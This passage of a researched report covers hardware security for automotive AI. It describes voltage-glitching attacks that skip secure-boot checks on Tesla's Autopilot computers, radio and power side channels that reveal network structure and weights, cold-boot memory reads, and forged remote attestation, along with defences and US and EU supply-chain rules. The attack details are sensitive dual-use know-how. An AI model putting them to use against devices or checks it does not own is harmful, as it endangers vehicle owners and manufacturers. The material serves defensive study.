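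The checker still has to keep up with the camera. VGG-16's layers have about 23 million inputs and outputs in total, so testing every layer twice at 30 images per second takes about 1.4 billion multiplications per second. MobileNet requires about 0.6 billion. Both rates are too high for the smallest microcontrollers, but a processor core like those in phones could probably handle them. A carmaker could use an accelerator from a supplier it doesn't trust, as long as it had a trustworthy core of this kind and a secure connection from that core to the brakes.

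## Extracting keys and models from devices in an attacker's hands

Checking an untrusted accelerator requires a trusted processor that runs genuine software and keeps a few numbers secret. Manufacturers use secure boot to block altered software and protected storage to hold the secret numbers. Both must withstand an attacker who owns the device and can take it apart, and they have failed on several car computers.

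### How secure boot works

When a device starts, its processor runs a short program that the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip. This program loads a second one from ordinary storage, checks that it is genuine, and runs it only if it passes. The second program checks a third in the same way, and so on until the operating system is running. Every later check depends on the first program and the data stored with it, so engineers call the two together the root of trust.

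The checks rely on digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each program with a private key that never leaves the company. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the device can check its software without storing a secret.

*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes the chain of start-up checks in Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's Autopilot computer. The chip permanently stores a hash of Tesla's root certificate, the file containing the public key at the top of the chain. At start-up, the fixed program reads the certificate from flash storage and compares its hash with the stored one. If they match, the processor uses the certificate to check a second certificate, the second to check a third, and the third to check the next program. An attacker can replace the root certificate in flash storage, but the replacement's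 hash won't match and start-up will stop.

The check is logically sound because nobody knows a practical way to make a false certificate with the right hash, but it still depends on the processor carrying it out correctly.

### How a voltage dip can skip a check

In simplified form, the fixed program compares the two hashes, jumps to an error routine if they differ, and otherwise continues to the next instruction, which starts the new software. The processor runs in time with a clock, and signals have to pass through its transistors before the next tick. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the voltage drops for a moment, a signal may arrive too late, and the processor may store a wrong value or fail to carry out an instruction. If it misses the jump to the error routine, it continues to the next instruction and starts the attacker's software.

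This is voltage glitching, a form of fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately disturbs a chip to cause an error. Christian Werling, one of the Tesla researchers, said in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* that the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code". A proof that the start-up program has no bugs would not prevent this, because it assumes that the processor carries out every instruction.

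Most attempts have no effect or crash the chip, but the attacker can restart it and try again. On one Hardware 4 chip, Kühnapfel and colleagues counted 292 successes in 60,083 attempts, or one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, they succeeded about every six seconds. One success is enough, because the processor then accepts the attacker's certificate and approves everything signed with the attacker's key.

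The equipment is cheap. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to assessing such risks, equipment for voltage glitching starts at tens of dollars, and equipment for electromagnetic pulses, which can have the same effect, starts at a few hundred.

### The attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, three doctoral students at Technische Universität Berlin presented an attack on Hardware 3, the previous version of the Autopilot computer. They used a board from a scrapped car and tools worth about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, which cites an interview in Der Spiegel.

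Keysight's *Security Highlight* explains that the part of the chip that checks the software has its own power line, so the students could disturb it without powerful electronics. They still needed several months to get the voltage dip right. The dip had to fall within a 25-microsecond window, about 40,000 clock cycles. When it worked, the computer started a recovery version of its operating system that allows logins, instead of the locked-down version that normally runs the car.

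The students then had full control of the software on the board. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of their talk, they could extract program code, user data and a device-specific key that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The user data included a video that the computer had deleted but not yet overwritten. They also confirmed that a hidden "Executive Mode" exists for driving without hands on the wheel. They could not access some of the other data because it was encrypted.

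Keysight, which sells equipment for such tests, was surprised that the chip had no protection against fault injection and thought any professional hardware laboratory could repeat the attack. NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in earlier Autopilot computers, was also vulnerable. In 2021, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues had used a voltage glitch to switch on a hidden factory program in the Tegra X2 and extract its decryption keys (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*).

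The Berlin students worked on a board outside a vehicle. Their attack did not give anyone remote control of a car, and there is no report that they used the extracted software to mislead a moving one. They told Der Spiegel that drivers need not worry, because an attacker would have to remove the computer and reinstall it along with the glitching equipment. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* similarly rates attacks on a stranger's car as difficult, since someone with a few minutes or hours can rarely remove and refit a control unit unnoticed. The car's owner, or the buyer of a scrapped car, doesn't need to avoid being noticed.

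### Tesla's response and Hardware 4

The students shared their findings with Tesla. Tesla promises on its *Product Security* page to investigate legitimate reports and make every effort to correct vulnerabilities quickly, but it does not appear to have responded publicly to their findings.

Hardware 4 has a new co-processor, and the researchers had to remove more components from the board. Otherwise the attack was mostly the same, and they noted "no new mitigations" in their slides. Hardware 4 appeared in 2023, so Tesla had probably finished its design before the talk, and the lack of new mitigations doesn't mean that Tesla ignored the report. The researchers also predicted that the opportunity for outsiders to analyse the system this way is closing.

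### Reading a network's structure from its radio emissions

An attacker who can't get past secure boot may still learn about a neural network by measuring side channels, which are physical effects that leak information, such as power use, timing or radio emissions. The currents in a chip change with the numbers it is processing, and changing currents give off weak radio signals.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, used these signals to work out the structure of networks on Google's Edge TPU, the accelerator in Coral devices. They wanted to know the type of each layer and settings such as the number and size of its filters. They had no access to the chip's internal design, so they removed the cooling fan from a development board and placed a small probe over the chip.

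A layer has about 5,500 possible configurations, so two layers together have about 30 million combinations, too many to test. The researchers instead worked through the network one layer at a time. They ran every configuration of the first layer on the same board, recorded the signals, and chose the configuration whose signal best matched that of the unknown network. They then fixed that layer and repeated the process for the second, for a total of about 11,000 tests.

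On 18 public image networks, the method correctly identified an average of 99.91% of the settings. The errors were small; for example, it reported 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days and the 242 layers of EfficientDet-Lite0 about a month.

The 99.91% does not cover the whole structure. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers also receive data from much earlier layers. Kurian and colleagues could not always tell which ones from the signals, and they assumed that the attacker would guess correctly. The attacker also has to run thousands of test networks on the device, which is easy on a development board but may be impossible on a locked product. The researchers told Google about the weakness.

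### Recovering the weights

TPUXtract did not recover any weights. The usual way to do so is to guess a weight and compare the guess with measurements. Many chips give off a slightly stronger signal when they handle a number with more 1s in binary. Suppose the attacker knows the inputs and wants to find out whether a weight is 3 or 5:

- if it is 3, the inputs 3 and 5 give 9 (1001) and 15 (1111), so the signal should be stronger for the input 5;
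- if it is 5, the same inputs give 15 (1111) and 25 (11001), so the signal should be stronger for the input 3.

Real signals are very noisy, so the attacker has to combine a huge number of measurements. Once the attacker knows one weight, they can predict the running total and move on to the next weight.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues did this on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. In both the original and the peer-reviewed version (2025), the target was a widely used image network with random weights instead of trained ones. They recovered 9,564 parameters from its first two layers on one board and 316 from its first layer on the other. On the first board, recording took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes of computing. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one computer, although many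 computers could share the work. The team considered a full extraction beyond its own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

Three members of this team took part in a more sceptical study in November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover an encryption key, 5,000 to make a working copy of a simple eight-layer image network, and 20,000 to copy the 11-layer VGG-11. Even 200,000 were not enough to copy ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million.

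Networks are harder to copy than keys partly because rounding can make two different weights produce identical results. The data also varies less in deeper layers, so the attacker has less to compare. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet recovered the exact weights of a complete trained network from an embedded device through this kind of side channel.

The measurements are improving. *Kraken* (2026) describes more efficient attacks on GPUs and reports that a desktop graphics card running a language model leaks a signal detectable beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. Side channels can also reveal a user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered the inputs to neural networks on Google's Edge TPU.

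An attacker who wants all the weights has easier options than measuring emissions. Lee and colleagues describe cold-boot attacks, which work because memory keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off. An attacker can move the memory chip to another computer and read any weights that the device did not encrypt. A successful glitch may also give access to all the weights at once. Tesla's Hardware 4 protects its weights by encrypting them and decrypting them only in the secure memory of its neural-network processor. But Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weights' encryption key among the things an attacker can extract, so the attacker could presumably decrypt the weights elsewhere.

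### What a copied model is worth

An attacker with a copy of the model can prepare attacks on its inputs or weights offline, trying as often as necessary unnoticed. Because cars of the same type usually run the same neural network, someone could extract it from a scrapped board, design a sticker that fools it, and put the sticker beside a road to fool cars they have never touched. Kühnapfel and colleagues mention searching for adversarial weaknesses as one use of their method but do not report doing so.

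An attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the model. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy can be almost as accurate as the original, can help the attacker design adversarial images, and takes far fewer measurements than an exact one. Knowing only the model's structure is also useful, because the attacker can train a new network with that structure and use it to design images that often fool the original too.

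Many security engineers would reply that a sound defence should not depend on keeping the model secret. In the 19th century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Robustness research largely follows this principle. The attacks used to compute RobustBench's scores have access to the model's weights, so the scores already account for an attacker who has stolen a copy. A robustness certificate also remains valid if the weights become public.

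Ideally, a network would resist attack even when the attacker has its weights, but current networks don't. Even the best models on RobustBench misclassify many images under attack, so keeping the weights secret gives some protection by making those images harder to find. This protection is fragile. A company can replace a leaked key with a new random number, but to replace leaked weights it has to retrain the network, and the new network may share many of the old one's weaknesses. The attacker also doesn't need an exact copy of the network, because one that agrees with the original 99% of the time is nearly as good, whereas a key that is 99% correct is useless.

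Secrecy also has a downside for the public. The Berlin students point out that the protections that keep competitors from Tesla's models also keep outsiders from camera recordings that could help explain a crash.

### Device keys and fleet secrets

The key the students extracted from the Autopilot board identifies only that board. Tesla can block it, and an attacker who wants to impersonate another car has to extract that car's key too. If each extraction takes a day, an attacker needs almost three years to collect the keys of 1,000 cars, but only a day to extract a secret that they all share.

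Bittner and colleagues found evidence of a shared secret in the Tegra X2. NVIDIA appears to have given the chip a set of 63 keys, one for each manufacturer, to protect data sent to the factory that writes it into the chips. Nobody can change these keys after production.

A model's weights are also a secret shared across the fleet. Even if the manufacturer encrypted them under a different key for each car, an attacker who decrypted them on one car would have the weights of every car with the same software.

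The most important keys should stay where even the operating system can't read them. In Hardware 4, a separate encryption circuit loads the chip's root key directly. Software can use the key through this circuit but can't read it, and the attackers apparently didn't extract it. Someone in control of the board could probably still use the key, but could not copy it to another computer.

### Making glitches harder

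Modern smartcards monitor their supply voltage and shut down when they detect a sudden drop. NVIDIA has patented a version in which parts of a chip with separate power lines monitor each other. Bittner and colleagues warn that some voltage drops may cause an error without triggering the sensor. An attacker can also use electromagnetic pulses, which don't depend on the power line. Pozzobon (2023) used them to run unauthorised code on Volkswagen and BMW control units without modifying the hardware.

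The start-up program can also repeat each important check. If the attacker has a 1 in 206 chance of skipping one check, and skipping a second is equally hard and independent, the chance of skipping both is

1/206 × 1/206 ≈ 1/42,400.

At 33 attempts per second, a second check raises the average time to success from 6 seconds to about 21 minutes, and a third would raise it to about three days. The attack would take less time if one long disturbance can affect several checks. It would take more if the program waits for a random time between checks, because the attacker then has to guess when each one will happen.

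Such measures work best when designers include them from the start, because no update can replace a program fixed in the chip. NVIDIA confirmed the weakness in the Tegra X2 and said all its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested blocking access to the power lines with metal shields and tough resin, but this only slows down an attacker who owns the device.

### Hiding the emissions

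Shielding and added noise can weaken a side channel, and a chip can shuffle the order of its multiplications so that the attacker doesn't know which weight produced which signal. Masking goes further by splitting each secret number into random parts. A weight of 37 might be 61 + (−24) for one image and −15 + 52 for the next. The chip multiplies each part by the input separately and adds the results, which gives the correct answer without the chip ever handling the number 37. Masking requires at least twice as many multiplications, and more complicated steps for operations that can't simply be split this way.

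Masking usually requires changes to the hardware, which owners of existing accelerators cannot make. Some of the TPUXtract researchers therefore developed a defence that works through training (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025, *No TPU Left Behind*). They trained several versions of each layer so that any combination gives good answers. The device chooses a version of each layer at random for every image. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 (3¹⁰) possible networks, and the attacker's measurements mix signals from all of them.

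On Google's Edge TPU, the defence changed accuracy by less than 1% and reduced the leakage in most of the network below the usual detection threshold. But the chip can't select a version of a convolutional layer before running it, so it has to run all of them and discard the results it doesn't need. Three versions therefore take roughly three times as much computation in those layers. The defence also protects only the weights, because it is designed for an attacker who already knows the network's structure.

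After the BarraCUDA attack, NVIDIA advised preventing physical access to the device. A factory may be able to do this for its robots, but a carmaker can't do it for cars it has sold.

### When remote attestation fails

Remote attestation lets a server check which software a device is running. At start-up, the device calculates a hash of its software. When the server sends it a random number, the device signs the number and the hash with a secret key and sends back the result. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old result. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the approved software, the server concludes that the device is running that software.

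This conclusion holds only if nothing but the genuine device has the key. An attacker who has extracted it can run any software on any computer, sign the hash of the approved software and send a valid answer. The Berlin students had extracted such a key from Tesla's entertainment computer earlier in 2023. Hackaday's *Jailbreaking Tesla Infotainment Systems* (2023) reports that the key let them move a car's identity to another computer without Tesla's help. The signature would not show that the answer was forged, but the server might detect a problem if the same car appeared in two places at once, and could then block the key.

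Attestation can fail even if the key stays in the device. If a glitch lets the attacker's program start before the device hashes its software, that program can supply the hash of the approved software, and the device will sign it. A carmaker that uses attestation to check model weights could then receive the correct hash from a car running altered weights.

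## Rules on where vehicle components may come from

A carmaker cannot prove by inspection that a chip has no backdoor, but it can choose its suppliers. In the United States, a 2025 Commerce Department rule limits that choice by banning some vehicle technology because of who made it, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it.

### What the US rule bans

The US rule took effect on 17 March 2025. It covers technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, wherever those companies operate. It applies to road vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) that communicate by radio, which includes nearly every new car. Its text in the US government's online collection of regulations (eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain*, 2025) sets out three bans.

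| Banned if Chinese or Russian | Starts with |
|---|---|
| Software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Any connected car from a manufacturer under Chinese or Russian control, whoever supplied the parts | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts not tied to a model year |

Connectivity means radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The hardware ban covers modems, external antennas and the programmable chips that directly enable this communication. An automated driving system is one that can do the whole job of driving for a sustained period, which excludes driver assistance that needs a human to watch the road.

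The software ban exempts firmware, which directly controls a single piece of hardware, and most open-source code. It also exempts code from before 17 March 2026, unless a company under a foreign adversary's control changes it later. One banned component, however small, makes the entire driving software count as Chinese or Russian.

At least 60 days before the first sale or import for a model year, the company must declare that the covered technology did not come from a banned source and that it has researched its supply chain. False statements can lead to criminal penalties. The final rule requires companies to keep supporting documents and provide them on request, rather than submit a full list of components as an earlier draft proposed. The government may check a declaration but does not have to.

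Companies can apply for an exception. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked for one so it could keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. The government does not publish its decisions on these requests.

### Why the rule leaves out LiDAR and AI chips

*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the reasons for the rule. The bureau fears that a foreign government could collect data from American cars or control them remotely, for example by disabling many at once to block roads. It argues that Chinese law can force companies to help the security services and keep that help secret. China also requires companies to report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, which could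 give its hackers a supply of unpatched weaknesses. One critic called these threats hypothetical. The bureau accepts that many of them are "forward-looking" and says it wants to act before anyone carries them out.

The hardware ban does not cover LiDAR, radar, cameras or the hardware for automated driving, including the central computer. An AI accelerator is therefore outside the ban unless the same chip directly enables the car's radio communication. The bureau recognises that Chinese LiDAR may threaten national security, but points out that sensors and internal computers rarely have their own external connection. It also considers the supply chains so varied that a ban would cost too much for the security gained, though it may regulate sensors later.

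This reasoning works fairly well against spying. A LiDAR with no radio has to send its data through the car's connectivity system, and *New restrictions on vehicle connectivity systems and automated driving systems*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, concludes that parts which transmit sensor data almost certainly fall under the rule. The reasoning is weaker against hardware that makes the AI give wrong answers, because the trigger for a trojan in an accelerator can arrive through the camera, with no radio link needed at that moment. A robustness result depends on the sensors, the accelerator and the memory, but the hardware ban leaves out the first two and covers memory only where it belongs to the connectivity system.

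The camera car that approached a stopped lorry at the start of this report had only driver assistance, so the rule would also not cover its driving software. It would cover only the car's communication system.

### Hesai and the bills in Congress

Hesai is the best-known Chinese LiDAR maker, and its AT128 was one of the two sensors in the 60 km/h spoofing test. In January 2024, the Pentagon put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing restricts the company's access to federal contracts and funding but does not ban its sensors from private cars. Hesai replied that its products are civilian and unrelated to military business, and it sued in May 2024.

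In the latest ruling, on 18 August 2026, an appeals court overturned an earlier decision in the Pentagon's favor and told the Pentagon to reconsider Hesai's listing (Xiao, 2026, *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*). The Pentagon must show Hesai the unclassified material behind the listing and give it time to respond, but Hesai stays on the list in the meantime. The dispute is about the company's ties to the military, so even a final ruling would not establish whether its sensors are safe.

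Regulators have gone further with drones. Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* describes a proposal by the US communications regulator that treats LiDAR on drones as military-grade technology but does not apply to cars.

For cars, the main proposal is the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which two senators introduced in April 2026. It would write restrictions on connected vehicles into law and add Iran and North Korea to the list of restricted countries. According to CBS News, its software and vehicle restrictions would start in 2027 and its hardware restrictions in 2030. A Senate committee approved the bill with two amendments on 22 July (Automotive Service Association, 2026, *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act*). The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House, and the committee's chairman,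 Ted Cruz, warned that it would need substantial changes to become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

The bill's limit on ownership could shut out a German carmaker because of its shareholders. CBT News' *Senate panel advances bill to ban Chinese vehicle tech* explains that companies with more than 15% Chinese ownership could not sell vehicles in the United States. Chinese investors own about 20% of Mercedes-Benz. Security is also not the bill's only motive, since its findings, in the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), mention threats to American industrial competitiveness.

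### Does origin say anything about trustworthiness?

The security argument for such rules has four premises:

- Nobody can establish by inspection that a complicated chip has no backdoor.
- Some governments can force suppliers to add a backdoor or hand over access.
- Those governments have a motive to do so.
- Parts from other countries are less likely to contain a backdoor, and switching to them is worth the cost.

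The first premise is largely right, because testing and imaging can reveal little about a trojan. The second and third also have reasonable support. The bureau cites Chinese and Russian laws, as well as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure networks to prepare for later attacks. But none of this is evidence of a backdoor in a car part.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Suppose a car has 100 chips, five of them from a country under suspicion. If one in 1,000 of that country's chips has a backdoor, compared with one in 100,000 from elsewhere, the car contains 0.00595 compromised chips on average. Replacing the five with chips from elsewhere cuts this average by 83%, to 0.001. If only one in 10,000 of the suspect chips has a backdoor, the same replacement cuts the average by 31%, from 0.00145 to 0.001. Both sets of numbers are invented,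 and no public data could show which is closer to the truth.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case would be. A government that controls a supplier could affect every car with that supplier's part at the same time, causing a country-wide common-cause failure. A ban forces that government to infiltrate a company abroad instead of giving orders to one at home. This is probably the best reason for an origin rule, and it applies most strongly to connectivity systems, which a government could reach remotely.

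### Chips with several nationalities

A chip's origin is often hard to define. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chipmaker, has supplied a driving chip for models from GAC Toyota, a Chinese-Japanese joint venture. According to Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics' Yu Kai Responds to BIS New Rules* (2026), it also licenses its designs to customers, who develop their own chips and choose a manufacturer. The manufacturer may be TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or a Chinese foundry. A European company could therefore sell a chip that contains Chinese design blocks and was made in a South Korean factory.

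The US rule is meant to handle this by restricting parts based on who designed, developed, manufactured or supplied them, so a Chinese design is still restricted if a Taiwanese factory makes the part. But the importer has to find out who was involved at every stage, mostly from its own suppliers. Fraunhofer IZM, a German electronics research institute, notes that global supply chains make safety-relevant parts difficult to trace.

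Counterfeits make it harder to control where components come from. Fraunhofer IZM describes a grey market in surplus chips, factory rejects and illegally recycled used chips. Osborne reports that counterfeits are entering global distribution channels. A relabelled chip may carry the name of a trusted American company. The rule only bans importing a prohibited part "knowingly", which includes ignoring clear warning signs, so a carmaker deceived by a good forgery may not have broken it.

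### Trusted suppliers with compromised products

A supplier in a friendly country can also be attacked. One of the bureau's examples is SolarWinds, an American software company. Russian intelligence secretly altered one of its updates, which affected more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. Buying only from American companies would not have prevented this. The rule also does not treat a part as Chinese merely because Chinese citizens worked on it at a foreign company. This avoids discrimination against employees, but the risk of a dishonest engineer of any nationality has to be addressed separately.

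The bureau's description of another example, which involves no hostile supplier, closely matches the Berlin students' attack on Tesla's entertainment computer. Tesla is an American carmaker, and the computer uses an American company's processor.

Parts from suspect countries can also fail because of honest mistakes. Hesai's sensors stopped working on 29 February 2024 because a firmware update had not allowed for the leap year, according to The Trucker. A ban on Chinese LiDAR would have prevented this failure, but only by accident, since programmers at any company can make the same mistake. A ban also would not stop an outsider from spoofing the replacement sensor with a laser.

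A component's origin therefore helps in judging the risk that a government will put pressure on its supplier, but it is poor evidence about most other risks. A carmaker that replaced every Chinese part would still need error correction, fault-resistant start-up checks and a way to verify its AI accelerator's results.

### Duties that apply whatever the origin

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from doorbell cameras to operating systems, and applies them to every manufacturer that sells in the EU. The manufacturer has to assess the risks before designing the product, check the components it buys from others, and sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter.

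The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most others on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The warning may come before a fix exists, as under the Chinese reporting rule that worries the American bureau, but the European duty covers only vulnerabilities that someone is already exploiting.

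European authorities can still consider origin when they judge how serious a product's risk is, because they can take into account non-technical factors such as a foreign government's influence over the supplier.

The Act excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, including cars. That regulation applies the cybersecurity requirements of UN Regulation 155, which have covered new types of vehicle since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The carmaker must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks, including those from its suppliers, from development until after the cars are on the road. Regulation 155 lists manipulated sensor data and hardware engineered to enable an attack among its threats, but it doesn't name any country.

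Such duties give an honest manufacturer reason to find a start-up program vulnerable to glitching, or a date error, before selling the product. They are less effective against a supplier that hides a trojan, because such a supplier can submit the same paperwork as an honest one, and an approval authority can inspect a chip no better than the carmaker can. For the same reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security refused to accept compliance with the car industry's cybersecurity standard as enough by itself, though it does consider that standard and Regulation 155 when a company applies for an exception.

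The two approaches address different problems, so a government could sensibly use both. For a car's AI accelerator, however, the American rule does not restrict where the hardware comes from, and the European rule relies mainly on the carmaker's own risk management.

### China's questions about an American chip

Chinese officials have used much the same argument against an American company. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The H20 is a data-centre chip, not a car part, and NVIDIA designed it for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had said it expected to resume H20 sales in China after a US ban.

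The regulator correctly noted that American lawmakers had proposed requiring tracking functions in exported AI chips. It also said that American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The lawmakers' proposals are not evidence that existing chips have tracking functions, and the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would allow remote access or control. In a longer statement on 5 August, it also denied building in kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would give hackers a weakness to exploit. However, a dishonest company could issue the same denials, and inspecting the other country's chips is as hard for Chinese customers as for American ones. Neither the regulator nor NVIDIA published a test of the H20 that outsiders could repeat.
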